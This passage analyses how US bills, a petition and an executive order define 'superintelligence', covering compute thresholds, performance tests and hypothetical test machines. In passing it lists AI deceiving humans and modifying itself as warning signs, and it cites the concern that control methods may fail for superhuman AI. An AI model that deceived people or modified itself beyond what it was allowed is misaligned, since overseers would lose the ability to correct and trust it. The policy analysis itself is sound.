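Self-modification is on a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that is separate from both tests, along with deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes it as a warning sign, but Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill bans systems with these characteristics. Casar's statement that the bill would immediately halt dangerous capabilities, such as AI developing new AI in place of humans, fits Roll Call's reading. If that reading is right, the list could affect companies sooner than the definition does, because AI systems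 already do part of the work of developing new AI.

The pause on advanced AI has a simpler threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. With 10,000 chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, a company would reach this threshold in about 12 days and the 10²⁶ threshold in S. 2938 in about four months. Such limits are easy to check, but they measure the computing used to train a system rather than what it can do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years.

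### The petition's higher threshold

The Future of Life Institute's statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. This definition is much more demanding than either bill's. A ban based on it would still allow an AGI as good as most experts, or even one that only equalled the best of them.

The petition's demand appears in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill. The petition, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This ban could therefore end, unlike the permanent one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

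A high threshold is awkward for a ban on development, because someone has to recognise the forbidden system before it exists. A laboratory can't show that a system outperforms all humans at essentially everything until it has built and tested the system, and by then it has broken the ban. Petitioners can leave this problem to legislators, who have to solve it when they write the law.

### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

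According to the full text in the Hindustan Times, the executive order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code gives "artificial intelligence". It therefore requires no level of performance. The definition in the Code comes from a 2020 law and covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Such a system takes in information about its surroundings, automatically turns it into a model, and uses the model to produce options. S. 2938 defines ordinary AI in nearly the same way.

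A modern spam filter fits this description. People want it to separate junk from real mail, it learns a model from earlier messages, and it decides where each new one goes. Route planners and film recommenders may well qualify too. A pocket calculator does not, because it builds no model from what people type into it. The order therefore covers a lot of software that people wouldn't normally call superintelligent.

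*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) describes the name change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Trump objected to the word "artificial", which he said made the technology sound fake. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, the new name conveys the "true capabilities" of today's systems.

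The order has little legal effect. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. On the same day as the order, six technology companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits for their most advanced models. The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI, so the accord's title is not evidence that the companies promised anything about superintelligence in the usual sense.

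The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition for Congress to adopt. His proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify or replace the existing definition of AI, and include any changes needed in other laws. It must also reflect the capabilities that the order describes, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking creativity. These phrases contain no comparison with human performance, so a definition that followed them closely might still set no threshold.

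By the end of November, the proposal had not been published, and the press had not reported that Kratsios had submitted it. Arnold & Porter note that the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, so he may still have met the deadline. The new definition is therefore unknown, and the old one still applies.

According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump wrote on the day the proposal was due that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon require the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) explains that a binding rule would probably require a formal procedure with a cost-benefit analysis. Companies might also challenge it in court as compelled speech.

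A new definition from Congress could matter more than the name, because other laws rely on the existing definition. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, for example, uses it to define AI. If Congress raised the threshold to something like the petition's and applied it to all these laws, they would no longer cover any system that exists today.

### The same words for AGI and superintelligence

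Another Senate bill, S. 2604, introduced in July 2025, concerns the possible effects of AGI on national defence. According to BillTrack50's summary, AGI in this bill means AI that could potentially "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". In September 2025, S. 2938 used nearly the same words to define artificial superintelligence.

The other two conditions in S. 2938 barely distinguish superintelligence from AGI. An AGI with the skills of a good human programmer could work alone for long periods and might well be able to alter its own code. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses AGI, and Roll Call defines it that way too, but an AGI can meet all three of the bill's conditions without surpassing any human.

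| Text | Minimum lead over people | Which people | How much they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | None | Not specified | Most domains or tasks |
| Sanders-Casar bill, performance test | Any lead | Not specified | Most domains |
| Petition | Significant | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Executive order | No comparison | No comparison | No comparison |

The wording affects existing products. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, and AGI means matching people across a broad range of tasks, then Astra was an artificial superintelligence under the summary of the same date, and a law with that wording would have banned it. To qualify under the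 later version, Astra would have to exceed human performance in most domains. It might if "human" means the median adult, but this is much less likely if it means the best specialists.

If the Sanders-Casar bill became law while the order was in force, agencies would have to enforce a ban on "artificial superintelligence" while calling every legal AI system "Super Intelligence". The bill has its own definition, so the ban would not extend to spam filters, but readers of official letters about the ban would have to check which meaning was intended.

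### Acting early or defining the target exactly

Supporters of a low threshold want the law to apply before the danger arrives. *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, reports their argument that existing methods of controlling AI may fail once it surpasses human intelligence, and that even limited experiments could have irreversible results. If so, a law that applies only after clear proof of superintelligence comes too late. Drink-driving laws similarly set the limit well below the level at which most drivers would crash. The argument is stronger if the time between AGI and superintelligence is short.

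*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post by a member of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, supports S. 2938 because the bill would help the government understand AI now and let it act later. The post recommends going beyond the bill by requiring disclosure before training begins and before a company uses a system internally, since a superintelligence could be dangerous even if it were never sold.

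The Sanders-Casar bill has supporters at AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support for a ban doesn't necessarily mean that they prefer the bill's definition of superintelligence to a narrower one.

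The main argument against a low threshold is that nobody can be sure what it covers. *Superintelligence ban* reports the objection that a ban would be hard to define and enforce because no precise threshold separates advanced AGI from superintelligence. A developer who faces prison for crossing an unclear line will stay well away from it, and may give up systems the sponsors never meant to ban. Casar says he is excited about the medical breakthroughs AI could bring, but a system that could make them might also exceed most people in most domains, in which case his bill would forbid it.

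Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He did not single out the definition for criticism. Trump objects to almost any restriction, so a more exact definition would presumably not change his mind.

The critics seem right about the wording and the supporters about the timing. A law could satisfy both by reserving "superintelligence" for systems far beyond the best humans and attaching the early duties to things regulators can measure, such as the number of computing operations used in training or the share of AI research a system does alone. The 1994 federal assault weapons ban similarly named particular models and listed features, but manufacturers sold very similar guns without those features. AI companies could likewise train a model just below a computing limit.

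The Sanders-Casar bill already has a computing threshold and a list of warning signs, so it would lose little protection if its performance test required a large lead over the best humans. It would also no longer risk banning AGI under another name. Requiring a large lead would not work for S. 2938, which has a computing threshold but needs a term for the systems its officials should look out for. A low performance threshold would do almost no harm in that bill.

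### Where the two bills stand

Neither bill has become law. S. 2938 was referred to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2025, the day its sponsors introduced it. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 2938* still listed the referral as the latest action, and only one of the committee's 28 members was a cosponsor.

The Sanders-Casar bill did not yet have a number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September 2026. The Los Angeles Times said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

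### The four test machines

| Machine | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Sanders-Casar bill, 23 September | Petition | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast machine | Probably | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Large-memory machine | Probably | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Self-improving machine | Doubtful | Doubtful, but has a precursor characteristic | No | Yes |
| Fixed machine | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its lead is significant | Yes |

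The fast machine matches the median adult at everything, which is enough for the second condition in S. 2938 if "human" means an ordinary person. It could presumably work alone for long periods. A median adult can't rewrite an AI system, but the fast machine could learn a lot of programming within weeks, so it potentially has the capacity to modify itself. It is probably an artificial superintelligence under this bill. Its speed helps only with the last condition, and the same machine at human speed might also qualify after studying for longer. Whether it qualifies under the Sanders-Casar bill depends on whether doing the same work 100 times faster counts as exceeding human performance, which the bill's sponsors have not specified.

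The large-memory machine is in nearly the same position under S. 2938, since it is at human level and could learn to program. The Sanders-Casar wording of 3 September would have covered the machine because it matches people. The later wording probably does not, because the machine exceeds people only in memory and not in most domains.

The self-improving machine is below human level in most domains, so it fails the second condition in S. 2938. But the bill also includes AI that "can easily be modified" to qualify, and this machine builds better successors without help. Lawyers would have to decide whether a successor is a modification or a new system. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the machine would probably fail the performance test, and it might pass the danger test only if its skill in AI research let it do serious harm. But it clearly has one of the precursor characteristics, so the new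 department could act against it before any successor became superintelligent.

The fixed machine meets the performance conditions of both bills. The rule against changing it does not exclude it from S. 2938, which requires only a potential capacity for self-modification. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, its owners would have broken the law by building it, and the new department would supervise its destruction, even if it had never changed its own code. The executive order puts the machine in a broad category that also includes spam filters.
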